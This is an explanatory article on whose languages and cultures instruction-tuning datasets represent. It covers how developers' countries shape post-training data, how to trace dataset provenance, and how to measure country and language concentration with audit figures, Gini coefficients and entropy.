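# Whose language and culture instruction-tuning datasets represent, and how their developers' countries shape them

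## What instruction datasets are and how their makers shape an assistant

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of instructions paired with good responses. Developers, the organisations that design and release datasets and models, use these datasets to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests. An instruction may be to work out a sum, write code, a recipe or a letter, or state the legal drinking age. Small datasets hold about ten thousand pairs and the largest hold hundreds of millions. The pairs may come from paid workers, volunteers, translation software or other language models.

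The makers of an instruction dataset decide what goes into it. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, write that curating data "imparts a viewpoint" about what a model should represent, and add that most creators of these datasets come from a few countries. A developer's country might therefore influence the assistant. Whether it does depends on a long series of steps, which are easiest to follow through a single example.

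### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict what comes next in a text, so it responds to an instruction with whatever might plausibly follow it on a page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a French prompt for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, continued with three more story prompts. InstructGPT, the same model after post-training (all the training that follows the base model), wrote the story.

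In *CIDAR*, Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues (2024) gave several assistants an Arabic request that translates roughly as "Suggest something suitable to say to my friend, whose father has died." Suppose an annotator, a person who writes, edits or rates examples under a developer's guidelines, answers, "I'm so sorry about your dad. Would you like me to bring dinner round?"

In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce that response. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss

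$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. If the probability of "dinner" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its share of the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.7. The formula treats every token alike. Nothing in it marks "sorry" as close to indispensable and "dinner" as one household's habit, so the model learns both in the same way.

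Preference optimisation comes next, and trains the model towards responses that raters preferred over others. Set a second response beside the first: "May God forgive him and have mercy on him, and grant you patience." A rater picks one. In the method of Ouyang and colleagues, many such choices train a reward model, which gives any response a score $r$. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

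$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a lead of two points means the reward model expects A to win about 88 per cent of the time. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring text. Direct preference optimisation, a later and simpler method, leaves out the reward model. It works on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the model as it stood before this stage for comparison. Either way, a taste for dinner over prayer (or the reverse) becomes a number that the training pushes up, and it can spread to requests that no rater ever saw.

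Preference data can be made without human raters. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its preference data includes 125,000 pairs of responses that a GPT model judged and another 125,000 that were not judged. For the unjudged pairs, the developer had a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, write the "preferred" response and a much smaller Qwen model write the "rejected" one, assuming that the larger model writes better.

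Many recent pipelines add another stage of reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that in this stage a fixed rule replaces the reward model and checks whether an answer is right. This works for arithmetic, but a condolence message has no right answer to check, so its tone has to come from the other stages, from a judge model, or from what the base model learned from web text.

### The choices behind one example

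An instruction dataset includes condolence messages only if someone wants them there. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "aboutness" for what people in a culture care to talk about. Its example is beer reviews, a standard test material in language technology that means little where nobody drinks beer. Holidays also differ between cultures, and a developer who asks for "seasonal writing tasks" in an Ohio office will probably collect Thanksgiving toasts. Even a procedure with no cultural intent can determine which topics are included. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, chose the mix for one of their datasets by adding each category of example to a small base set and checking scores on tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge, chat and precise instruction-following. Condolence messages, however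 good or numerous, would be unlikely to raise those scores enough to be included.

The choice of language affects how politeness is expressed. English has one word for "you", but a French writer addressing a mourner must choose between *tu* and *vous*, which signals how close the two of them are. Offers of help, such as bringing dinner, also differ between languages. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that Polish speakers can make such offers in the imperative, which would sound rude in English, where people ask a question instead. A model that learns to make kind offers by asking "Would you like me to...?" is also learning an English convention.

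Developers rarely write a dataset from scratch, so they also choose source text. Ouyang and colleagues drew mainly on prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Other developers use templates to turn existing test questions into instructions, or collect questions from websites. If the source for our example is an American advice column on feeding a bereaved family, the dinner is a casserole baked in a nine-by-thirteen-inch dish at 350 degrees Fahrenheit, and the flowers cost fifty dollars. The model then also learns a system of measurement, though nobody intended this. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) treats units and currencies as defaults of this kind, which appear when a user has not specified a system.

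Someone then has to write the response. One writer might tell the friend to take all the time he needs for himself, while another might remind him that his mother will lean on him now and that he should have her live with him. Each would think the advice ordinary, but each has taken a position on what a son owes his family. When a model writes the response, the result is called synthetic data, and the author's location is harder to state. Ettinger and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to generate responses to the chat prompts in one of their supervised fine-tuning datasets. A user's request for words of comfort could thus enter a dataset made in Seattle with an English answer from a model made in Hangzhou, which had itself learned from text from many countries.

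Guidelines define what "good" means for authors and raters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote such instructions, answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. A rule against assuming anyone's religion, which seems just as harmless, would remove the prayer from the condolence and keep the mention of dinner, and a reader in Cairo might find the result cold. Singh and colleagues instead encouraged contributors to send examples representative of their own language, culture, literature, history and region. Rules about topics also don't control everything an assistant writes. Alyafeai and colleagues left religion out as too sensitive a subject, yet one of the assistants' answers they print for the condolence request is a string of prayers, as would be expected in Arabic.

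Developers also filter out examples after they are written. Ettinger and colleagues discarded, among other things, examples with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values in the model's written reasoning. The precaution makes sense when Chinese models supply the text, but someone had to decide what counts as a Chinese political value, and they list no filter for any other country's political values. A filter can also have a cultural effect without a cultural purpose. Ettinger and colleagues also excluded examples under non-commercial licences, and CIDAR, a dataset built to represent the Arab region, has such a licence.

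The last method is translation, which many developers use to reach languages they cannot write in. Some translate both the instruction and the response, while others translate only the instruction and have a model write a new response in the target language. Both methods keep the original choice of subject. Alyafeai and colleagues began with English examples descended from Alpaca, a Stanford dataset that an OpenAI model had largely written, and had another OpenAI model translate them into Arabic. Human reviewers then replaced content that did not fit the new setting. They could simply change a name like "John Smith" to "Ali Khalid", but a request for the best tourist sights in an American state needed a new place name in the instruction and an entirely new response. The reviewers often preferred to add material about the country where they were born or lived, so localising a dataset for "the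 Arab world" in practice means localising it for the parts the reviewers come from.

### Language, locale, knowledge and values

An audit has to record four properties of each example separately: the language of the text, the locale it concerns (a place with its own laws, customs and facts), the knowledge it contains, and the values it favours. Calling an example "Arabic" or "American" does not distinguish between these properties.

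Language is the easiest of these to detect, but the most misleading as a stand-in for the others. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that French is an official language in 29 countries. Those countries do not all have the same tax year, for example. The paper distinguishes fluency, the ability to write a language well, from localisation, the ability to fit an answer to the circumstances of the people who speak it. Researchers often blur the two for convenience. *Self-Alignment* (2024) pairs each of its test languages with a single country, though it acknowledges that languages do not correspond to countries so simply.

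Locale also differs from the place where an example originated. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, tag training examples by the place the content concerns and state that this is not the origin of the data. One of their examples asks in English about the importance of the Baisakh Purnima festival and of visiting Lumbini, the Buddha's birthplace in Nepal. Another asks for a line about a knight and a "Crescent King" in Brazilian Portuguese. It is tagged "Brazil", although only its dialect relates to Brazil.

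| Example | Language | Locale | Knowledge needed | Values at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to say to a friend whose father has died | Arabic | Not stated; many countries fit | What mourners say and do | Piety, privacy, a son's duty |
| Why Baisakh Purnima matters | English | Nepal | What the festival marks | How much reverence the answer shows |
| A user's regret over the Brexit vote | English | United Kingdom | The 2016 referendum | National or European loyalty |
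| The legal drinking age | Indonesian | Indonesia, presumably | One number | Few |

A model may be able to retrieve Indonesia's drinking age and still give the American one to someone who asks in Indonesian. Mor-Lan and colleagues call what the model can retrieve its capability, and what it assumes when the user has not named a country its propensity. A test that names the country in the question measures only capability.

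Knowledge and values are harder to separate, as Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge about their own categories. A community's common sense includes both facts, such as what happens to a dropped glass, and judgements, such as how people should marry. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024) places knowledge and values on the same branch of its classification, apart from linguistic form. A workable rule for an auditor is to ask what a well-informed local would say about a bad answer. "That's wrong" points to a fault of knowledge, "we wouldn't put it like that" to one of form, and "I don't agree" to one of values. A single message of condolence can have all three faults.

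### Developer, staff, annotators and users

The phrase "an American dataset" similarly obscures the mix of people involved. A developer's national origin is the country of its headquarters, but its staff may be of any nationality. The Canadian company Cohere led the project that produced the Aya dataset, which had named authors at institutions in Beijing, Copenhagen, Limerick and Dhahran, and registered contributors in 119 countries. Calling the dataset Canadian is correct, but an auditor would learn very little from that about who wrote the Yoruba examples.

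The annotators are another separate group. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, stress that the values annotators apply often come from people with authority over them, such as a project manager or a paying client. Ouyang and colleagues said that they had aligned their model to their annotators' preferences, to their own as writers of the guidelines, and to those of the customers whose prompts they used. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. An annotator in Manila who follows guidelines written in San Francisco may or may not pass on mostly San Francisco's idea of a good answer, so the annotator's nationality alone does not show whose idea the data reflects.

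Users differ from all of these groups and from one another. Customers build products with the assistant, and end users type requests to it. Ziems and colleagues use the term "indirect stakeholders" for people who never use the assistant but are affected by its output. The bereaved friend is one of them. He receives the message and would be hurt by the wrong condolence phrase, but he had no part in creating the dataset, writing the guidelines or choosing the assistant.

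Anyone auditing such a dataset needs to ask how far the developer's national origin predicts what the assistant says, and for which users. Users matter because the same default can suit someone in Ohio, mildly irritate someone in Melbourne and mislead someone in Sanaa. The effect of national origin is hard to isolate because many other causes can produce the same sentence. Suppose an assistant answers the Arabic request with an offer of dinner and no prayer. An American annotator may have written that response, or an Egyptian annotator may have written it under an American guideline. A translation program may have translated it from English, or a Chinese model may have generated it. The base model may also have learned it from the web before any instruction tuning.

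## How to establish who made a dataset and in which country

Unlike the other possible causes, the developer's country can simply be looked up, but an auditor must first identify the right developer. The name on a download page is often wrong because developers merge datasets into collections, other people upload copies under new titles, and documentation gets lost. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 post-training datasets and compared the licences it found with those listed on hosting sites. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and datasets, listed no licence for 69 per cent of the datasets. Searching the papers and code repositories behind them reduced that share to about 30 per cent. These figures cover licences rather than national origin, but the same uploaders fill in the rest of the page, so it is an unreliable source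 for who made the data.

### From the download page to a country

Suppose an auditor is examining a copy of the Flan Collection that someone has uploaded. Google assembled the collection from hundreds of older datasets, including SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Stanford researchers had crowdworkers write the questions, and Google wrote the templates that turn them into instructions. The uploader only copied the data, so the audit needs entries for Google and Stanford, with a note of what each contributed.

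The fullest use of this method is in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the Data Provenance Initiative's second audit. The AI researchers had to trace every dataset back to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories, websites and papers. Software can now do part of this work. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a system that maps datasets as a graph, with an arrow wherever one inherits from another. It starts from a recent dataset and traces its ancestors as far back as it can before moving to the next dataset. Datasets with no ancestors are the roots of the graph, and *Tracing the Roots* (2026) drew 570,000 varied instructions from the roots alone. An auditor looking for original makers should also start there. But software can follow only written references, and *OpenDataArena* describes dataset documentation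 as informal and inconsistent.

The next step is to list every organisation behind the release. Longpre and colleagues use the affiliations given on the paper, repository or Hugging Face page that first published the dataset, and leave out the owners of the source text. This rule attributes SQuAD to Stanford rather than to Wikipedia, the source of its text. It also attributes Alpaca to Stanford rather than to OpenAI, although an OpenAI model wrote most of the dataset.

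The next step is to assign each organisation a country. Longpre and colleagues use the location of its headquarters. Where a paper gives only partial details, *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) uses a helpful order of fallbacks, which it applied to 58,000 papers on language technology. It looks first for a national ending on the author's email address, then a country name, then a postal code that matches a city, and finally a known university's email domain or name. This method finds the author's workplace, which may not be in the same country as the headquarters. Meta's AI research group has a laboratory in Paris, for example, and a dataset made there is American by headquarters and French by workplace. Recording both takes little work and is useful because the headquarters is a better guide to who sets company policy, and the workplace to who probably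 wrote the annotators' guidelines.

Some dataset makers aren't based in any one country. BigScience and BigCode are international research collectives, and Masakhane is a network of researchers working on African languages. Longpre and colleagues counted such groups as international or continental. The alternative is to divide a collective among the countries of its members' institutions. This works for a group with a few known members, but it is close to guesswork for one with hundreds.

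Joint releases also need a counting rule, because different rules give different totals for each country. If two American universities and a Chinese company publish a dataset together, counting it once for each organisation, as Longpre and colleagues do, gives the United States two entries and China one. Counting it once for each country gives them one each, and splitting a single entry equally among the organisations gives them two-thirds and one-third. The first rule favours countries whose institutions publish in large groups. For a dataset like Aya, with authors at institutions on several continents, the choice of rule affects the totals more than any error in looking up addresses.

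Another approach is to assign a dataset the country of the dataset it was derived from. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) does this for models, assigning a hobbyist's fine-tuned model the country of its base model family. Applied to data, this rule would make CIDAR American, because its examples descend from Alpaca. That seems wrong, because CIDAR's reviewers replaced content that did not suit Arab readers, but the rule seems about right for an unedited machine translation of Alpaca. An auditor can record the countries of the released dataset and the original dataset separately, then check how much the data changed between them.

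The maker's country should also be recorded separately from the country the data is about. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of more than 13,000 records of language-technology datasets, reports that its first automated pass sometimes labelled a dataset with its authors' country when the content had no connection to that country. In the corrected inventory, Chinese institutions had a part in 75 per cent of the datasets about China, but Egyptian institutions had a part in only 11 per cent of those about Egypt. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to judge, outsiders had produced most of the datasets about the country. Robert Mahari, who co-led the 2023 audit, says in MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* that a Turkish dataset made mainly by people in the United States and China might contain nothing of cultural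 significance to Turkey.

### What the Data Provenance Initiative counted

The 2025 audit covers 3,717 text datasets in 108 collections, from 534 organisations in 60 countries. All are public post-training datasets, for either supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation. Longpre and colleagues chose them from Hugging Face's most downloaded datasets, from surveys, and from the data behind popular open models. They also searched catalogues of Arabic, Indian and South-East Asian data and asked language-model experts what was missing. Searching for popular datasets probably favoured American ones, but using the regional catalogues worked against this bias, so it would be hard to attribute the results to a failure to look outside the West.

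| Continent of the maker's headquarters | Share by count (%) | Share by tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 61.5 | 38.4 |
| Europe | 24.0 | 55.4 |
| Asia | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Oceania | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Africa | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| South America | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Longpre and colleagues calculated the text percentages in the first column by collection, not across the 3,717 individual datasets. An appendix explains that this kept a collection of several hundred datasets from repeating its maker's name several hundred times. They then counted each release towards every organisation involved. One collection out of 108 would be 0.9 per cent, so South America's 0.2 per cent must be a share of a larger total, presumably the number of pairs of a collection and an organisation. If so, with 534 organisations in the audit, South America has perhaps one or two entries. The difference between Africa and South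 America is therefore meaningless, but the gap between either of them and North America is far too large to be an accident of counting.

North America has more entries than Europe but fewer tokens, and Europe has nearly four times as many tokens per entry. Longpre and colleagues don't explain this reversal when they discuss the continents, but the sizes of the collections may explain it. In the 2023 audit, a single multilingual collection, xP3x, held 886 million of the roughly 931 million examples, or about 95 per cent. The next largest had fewer than 11 million. With sizes this uneven, the token shares mostly reflect where the makers of a few giant collections have their headquarters. One or two of these in Europe would be enough to produce the reversal. It is unconfirmed whether xP3x is responsible, and the 2025 audit includes large collections that the 2023 audit did not. The Initiative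 released its data, so anyone can check by removing the largest collections one at a time and recalculating the shares.

The token column is also a weak measure of influence. Developers rarely train on all of a very large collection, and a few thousand carefully written examples can shape how an assistant responds more than millions of templated ones. The count is a better measure than the token column of who decides what a good answer looks like, though neither shows how often anyone used the data.

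According to the 2023 audit, the Allen Institute for AI contributed to 12.3 per cent of the datasets, the University of Washington to 8.9 per cent, Facebook AI Research to 8.4 per cent, Stanford to 6.8 per cent and New York University to 5.4 per cent. All five have their headquarters in the United States, the first two in Seattle. The percentages overlap because a dataset can have several makers. Longpre and colleagues warn that such contributors often only downloaded and compiled text that other people had written.

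Academic organisations helped create 69 per cent of the datasets in the 2023 audit but accounted for only 16 per cent of text releases in the 2025 audit. Universities' share may have fallen as companies and start-ups published more. But the second audit also added dozens of collections and counted collections instead of datasets, which gives less weight to any university with many small datasets in one large collection. Because of these changes, the two percentages should not be plotted on the same graph.

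### The Gini coefficient and the list of countries

The Gini coefficient expresses this kind of concentration as one number, from 0 when every country has the same amount to 1 when a single country has everything. To calculate it, sort the $n$ countries from the fewest datasets to the most and call their counts $x_1$ to $x_n$. Then

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

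Take five countries with 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1 datasets. In ascending order, the weighted sum is $1\cdot1 + 2\cdot1 + 3\cdot3 + 4\cdot5 + 5\cdot90 = 482$, so

$$G = \frac{964}{500} - \frac{6}{5} \approx 0.73$$

Now add five countries that have no datasets. The weighted sum becomes 982, and

$$G = \frac{1964}{1000} - \frac{11}{10} \approx 0.86$$

The same hundred datasets have the same makers as before, and only the list of countries is longer. In general, adding $k$ countries with nothing to a list of $n$ turns $G$ into

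$$G' = 1 - \frac{n}{n+k}(1 - G)$$

so a Gini coefficient published without its list of countries is hard to interpret.

Longpre and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.92 for the makers of text datasets, compared with 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. They do not say alongside the 0.92 which countries it covers. If it covers only the 60 countries that made a text dataset, extending it to the 197 on Nwatu and colleagues' list (the members and observers of the United Nations, plus Taiwan and Kosovo) would raise it to 0.98. If it already covers about 197, the coefficient among the 60 alone is 0.74. Both 0.74 and 0.98 indicate high concentration, but to quite different degrees.

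The choice of which countries to list matters even more for the audit's finding about change over time. The number of countries represented has risen every year, yet Longpre and colleagues found no significant change in the coefficient since 2013, and they call the rising number "an illusion of progress". In the five-country example, a sixth country publishing its first dataset would raise the coefficient from 0.73 to 0.76 if the list includes only countries that have made a dataset. On a fixed list of ten, it would lower the coefficient slightly, from 0.864 to 0.854. A list that grows with each newcomer can therefore make wider participation look like greater concentration. An auditor comparing two years should fix the list at the start and include countries with no datasets.

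The coefficient is also cumulative, so each year's value includes all datasets from earlier years, which dilutes any recent improvement. A change too small to reach statistical significance may still be real. The audit is therefore good evidence that newcomers have not reduced the lead of the largest producers, but weaker evidence about whether the datasets released in 2024 alone came from a wider range of countries than those released in 2014.

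### Do the United States and China make over half of it?

Ziems and colleagues state that the makers of instruction data are distributed across countries much like the developers of models, "over half of whom originate in the US or China", and cite Held and colleagues for the proportion. But Held and colleagues counted the affiliations on research papers. Their figure of over half is the two countries' combined share of papers that mention graphics processors, the chips used to train models, so it measures access to hardware.

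Held and colleagues also took 2,447 papers from LREC, a conference on language resources, as a sample of work that creates datasets and tests. More than 60 per cent came from Europe. Only about 3.5 per cent came from China, compared with 29.4 per cent in their sample of papers about models. The European share is surely inflated, because a European association runs the conference and had held it outside Europe only once. Even so, a country's share of modelling research was a bad guide to its share of dataset research, though the review uses it as one.

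The 2025 audit allows a more direct test of the claim that most datasets are American or Chinese, although its published shares are by continent. North America has 61.5 per cent by count, so the claim would fail only if Canada, Mexico and their neighbours accounted for more than 11.5 points of that and China's share were too small to make up the difference. This is very unlikely, so the claim is almost certainly right by count. It is wrong by tokens, because North America and all of Asia together have only 44.5 per cent. An auditor quoting the claim should therefore add "by number of releases" and cite the audit. "Mostly American" would be a more informative summary than "American or Chinese", since China probably contributes rather little to the total: Asia's 13.4 per cent also includes India, Saudi Arabia and others.

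Nwatu and colleagues' newer inventory, which runs to 2025, attributes 21.3 per cent of production to the United States and 61 per cent to the top ten countries together. From their counts, China's share is about 7 per cent, so the United States and China together fall far short of half. But the 21.3 per cent is a poor substitute for the audit's 61.5 per cent. The inventory covers every kind of dataset in the research papers of one field, the great majority of which are not instruction data, and it omits datasets that companies release only on Hugging Face. The calculation also uses only the 2,396 records that state both which country the data is about and where its makers work. Records that state no country more often include English (71 per cent, against 50 per cent of the others), and American institutions probably made many of those datasets. Nwatu and colleagues also count a dataset once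 for each pairing of a country that made it with a country it represents, so one built in two countries about three others counts six times. The difference between the two figures does show how much a national share can change when the definition of a dataset and the counting rule both change.

### Newer data and undisclosed data

The audit's selection of text datasets ends in mid-2024, and no later count by developer's country appears to cover instruction data specifically. A new count would have many candidates to check. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, found 570,802 datasets of all kinds on Hugging Face on 1 December 2025. The site has a region field, but they note that such details come mostly from uploaders and are often missing. Tallying that field would be quick but would provide little evidence of who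 made the data.

China's part has probably grown since the audit, though the best evidence concerns models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the Chinese share of new derivatives (models fine-tuned or adapted from an existing open model) rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026, while the European Union's share fell to 4 per cent. These shares can't be applied directly to datasets, because a developer in Lyon can fine-tune a Chinese model on American examples. But open models are also used to generate training data, as Qwen and DeepSeek models were for Olmo 3, and the headquarters rule classifies a dataset by its publisher, whichever model generated it. A repeat of the audit could therefore find few new Chinese datasets even if Chinese models were generating much of the text in American ones. To detect this, an auditor also needs to record which model generated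 each part of the data and who developed that model.

The largest companies also train their assistants on private data, and Longpre and colleagues say they cannot tell how far it fills the gaps in public datasets. It might fill some of them, because a company with paying customers in Brazil has a reason to commission Brazilian examples that a university doesn't have. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their training data. Ettinger and colleagues describe the sources of Olmo 3's training data in enough detail for an outsider to trace them, but the 2023 audit lists reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta on their leading models of that year as examples of developers not disclosing their sources.

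Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content used for training, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers post-training as well as earlier stages and requires the names of large public datasets, which an auditor can then trace. It requires much less detail about privately licensed data. It also sorts data by type of source, such as public datasets, web pages or users' conversations, so the auditor still has to work out each maker's country.

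Some makers will remain unidentified even after a long search. Leaving their examples out of the total means assuming that they resemble the rest, and reporting a range avoids this assumption. If American organisations made 50 per cent of a dataset's examples, organisations elsewhere made 30 per cent, and nobody can identify the makers of the remaining 20 per cent, then the American share is between 50 and 70 per cent. Dropping the unknowns would give 62.5 per cent, which implies more precision than the records support.

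## How to measure which languages and speakers a dataset covers

A dataset's languages are easier to identify than its makers, because anyone who reads a language can check whether the dataset contains it. But documentation often doesn't mention English, the most common language, because many researchers name a language only when it isn't English. In *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, the linguist Emily Bender recalls reminding computer scientists in 2018 that "natural language" is not a synonym for "English". In 2019, four other researchers independently named the remedy after her. The "Bender Rule" is to always name the language under study, even when it is English.

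Not all articles name the language they study. *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (Ducel, 2022) labelled nearly 1,000 conference articles by hand and trained software to label the rest. At LREC, the conference on language resources, 80 to 90 per cent of articles named their language. At ACL, a leading general conference on language technology, 30 to 40 per cent did not. People who publish datasets at a specialist conference therefore name the language fairly reliably, but an auditor can't assume that people who upload datasets to Hugging Face do the same.

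In instruction data, a request may be in one language and the response in another, as when someone asks in English for a letter in Yoruba. Such an example should count towards the language of the response, because the model learns to reproduce the response, but the language of the request should be recorded too.

The count also depends on which list of languages is used. Longpre and colleagues used ISO 639 codes in their 2025 audit. The two-letter set has one code for Arabic, while the three-letter set also has codes for Egyptian, Moroccan and other varieties, so the same text can count as one language or several. Including programming languages can inflate the count much further. CommitPackFT, a set of software edits, has the most languages of any collection in the 2023 audit, with 278, but nearly all of them are programming languages.

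### Datasets, examples or tokens

A language's share also depends on the unit counted. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) counted whole datasets, assuming that each represents a certain amount of effort put into a language. They didn't count examples because the number needed varies so much by task. They estimated that a competitive translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, while a competent question-answering system needs about 100,000 questions. Counting examples could therefore make a language with one large translation dataset look far better supplied than a language with several good sets of questions.

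The number of datasets depends partly on how the data is divided. The 2023 audit lists OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, as 19 datasets, but lists a version of it from another collection as one. Both entries have about 10,000 conversations and 20 languages.

Counting tokens exaggerates how much text a dataset has in poorly supported languages, because the software that cuts text into tokens usually splits a sentence into more pieces in those languages than in English. Longpre and colleagues measured the length of examples in characters to avoid this bias. But counting characters understates the amount of Chinese relative to English, because a Chinese sentence needs far fewer characters than its English translation.

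For a single instruction dataset, the share of examples and the share of characters together show fairly well how much of each language it contains. A language with 5 per cent of the examples but 1 per cent of the characters probably has mostly short answers, such as labels or single words, which teach a model little about writing in it. For a survey of many datasets, counting the datasets that include each language is safer, because one very large dataset can dominate the shares by example. In the 2023 audit, those shares would almost entirely reflect the giant xP3x collection.

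### A score for each country

The 2023 audit turns its list of languages into a score for each country. For country $k$, the score is

$$S_k = \sum_{l} \left( p_{kl} \times \sum_{i} w_{li} \right)$$

where $p_{kl}$ is the share of the country's people who speak language $l$, and $w_{li}$ is 1 if dataset $i$ contains that language and 0 if it doesn't. The inner sum is simply the number of datasets containing the language.

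Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's people speak a local language found in 2 datasets, and 30 per cent speak English, found in 90. The score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 90 = 28.2$, and English supplies 27 of it. If no dataset contains both languages, 28.2 is also the number of datasets that the average resident could use. But hardly anyone in the country is close to that average, and the score is the same whether or not the English speakers also speak the local language:

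| Languages a resident speaks | Datasets in those languages | Share of people if nobody speaks both (%) | Share if all English speakers speak both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 92 | 0 | 30 |
| English only | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Local language only | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Either way, 70 per cent of the people speak no English and have at most two datasets. The share with none could be 10 per cent or 40 per cent. The score is also a poor guide to progress, because it rises even when developers abroad build English datasets without considering the country. Four new English datasets would raise it by 1.2, as much as two new ones in the local language.

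On the audit's world map, English-speaking and Western European countries score highest, while most of Asia, Africa and South America has sparse coverage or none. Because English can raise a score so easily, low scores are more informative than high ones. Longpre and colleagues add that where Global South countries appear to be covered, the text and its dialect almost always come from North American or European makers and websites, though they found this hard to measure precisely.

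Dialect matters even where everyone speaks the named language. The United States must score near the top, yet Held and colleagues point out that written African American English was scarce until researchers began collecting social media posts, and that software is more likely to mislabel it as hate speech. Similarly, a dataset of formal Arabic would count in full towards Egypt's score. But the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes a test in which replacing one key term in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 per cent to about 65 per cent.

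Because $w_{li}$ is either 0 or 1, ten sentences of Yoruba also count as much as a million, and gibberish counts as much as good prose. A developer can therefore list 200 languages after adding a little poor text in most of them. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) call such inflated coverage "representation washing" in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*.

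### Entropy and equitability

A list of shares is more informative than a count of languages, but it is awkward to compare across datasets. Shannon entropy reduces it to one number. If language $l$ has share $p_l$, then

$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \ln p_l$$

which is 0 when one language has everything and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ languages have equal shares. The units mean little to most people, but $e^H$ converts them into the number of equally common languages that would give the same entropy. Dividing $H$ by $\ln n$ gives the normalised form, also called equitability, which runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it is higher when the shares are more equal.

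Suppose a dataset has 80 examples in English and 10 each in French and Hindi, and its developer then adds two in each of three new languages.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of languages | 3 | 6 |
| English share of examples (%) | 80 | 75 |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Equally common languages, $e^H$ | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Equitability, languages present | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Gini coefficient, languages present | 0.47 | 0.66 |
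| Equitability, fixed list of six | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Gini coefficient, fixed list of six | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The dataset has twice as many languages as before, but its diversity, measured as the equivalent number of equally common languages, has risen by only about 0.5. As with countries, whether the dataset has become more equal depends on which languages are counted. Both measures of equality get worse among the languages present in each version but improve on a fixed list of all six, which is again the list to use when comparing versions.

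### Why more languages have not meant more equality

The same pattern appears in real data. Joshi and colleagues calculated the entropy of the languages mentioned in each conference's papers and found a marked rise at several of the main conferences in the 2010s. Held and colleagues confirmed the rise in their own collection of papers, which runs to September 2022. They then divided entropy by its maximum possible value to get equitability, which had not significantly increased since the first ACL proceedings decades earlier. The Gini coefficient always stayed in the range they call "extreme inequality".

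Coverage can improve even when equitability stays level. If equitability stays at 0.5 while the number of languages goes from 100 to 400, the equivalent number of equally common languages doubles from 10 to 20. Research has spread across more languages, but more slowly than the list of languages has grown. Part of the early rise may be an artefact, because there was far less research in the early years and small samples tend to understate entropy. Held and colleagues could count only languages that a paper names, so their totals omit papers that study English without naming it. The true concentration is therefore probably higher than they report.

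The label "extreme inequality" deserves some caution too, because it comes from bands that the International Labour Organization uses for incomes. Equality is at least a conceivable goal for incomes, whereas equal numbers of papers per language would mean that a language with 200 speakers had as many as Hindi.

Longpre and colleagues' 2025 audit found the same pattern in training data. Its text datasets contain 502 languages from 21 language families, and the cumulative number jumped in 2019 and 2023 as large multilingual collections appeared. But the Gini coefficients for languages were still above 0.7 in 2024 and had not improved significantly since 2013, except that text became somewhat less concentrated when grouped by language family.

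The audit attributes most of the improvement to a few very large projects, such as xP3x, and notes that newer datasets are still mostly in one language, which keeps concentration high. For example, suppose English has 100 datasets and a new release adds one dataset for each of 200 other languages. English then has a third of the total. If developers publish 300 more English datasets, its share rises to two-thirds, while the number of languages covered stays the same.

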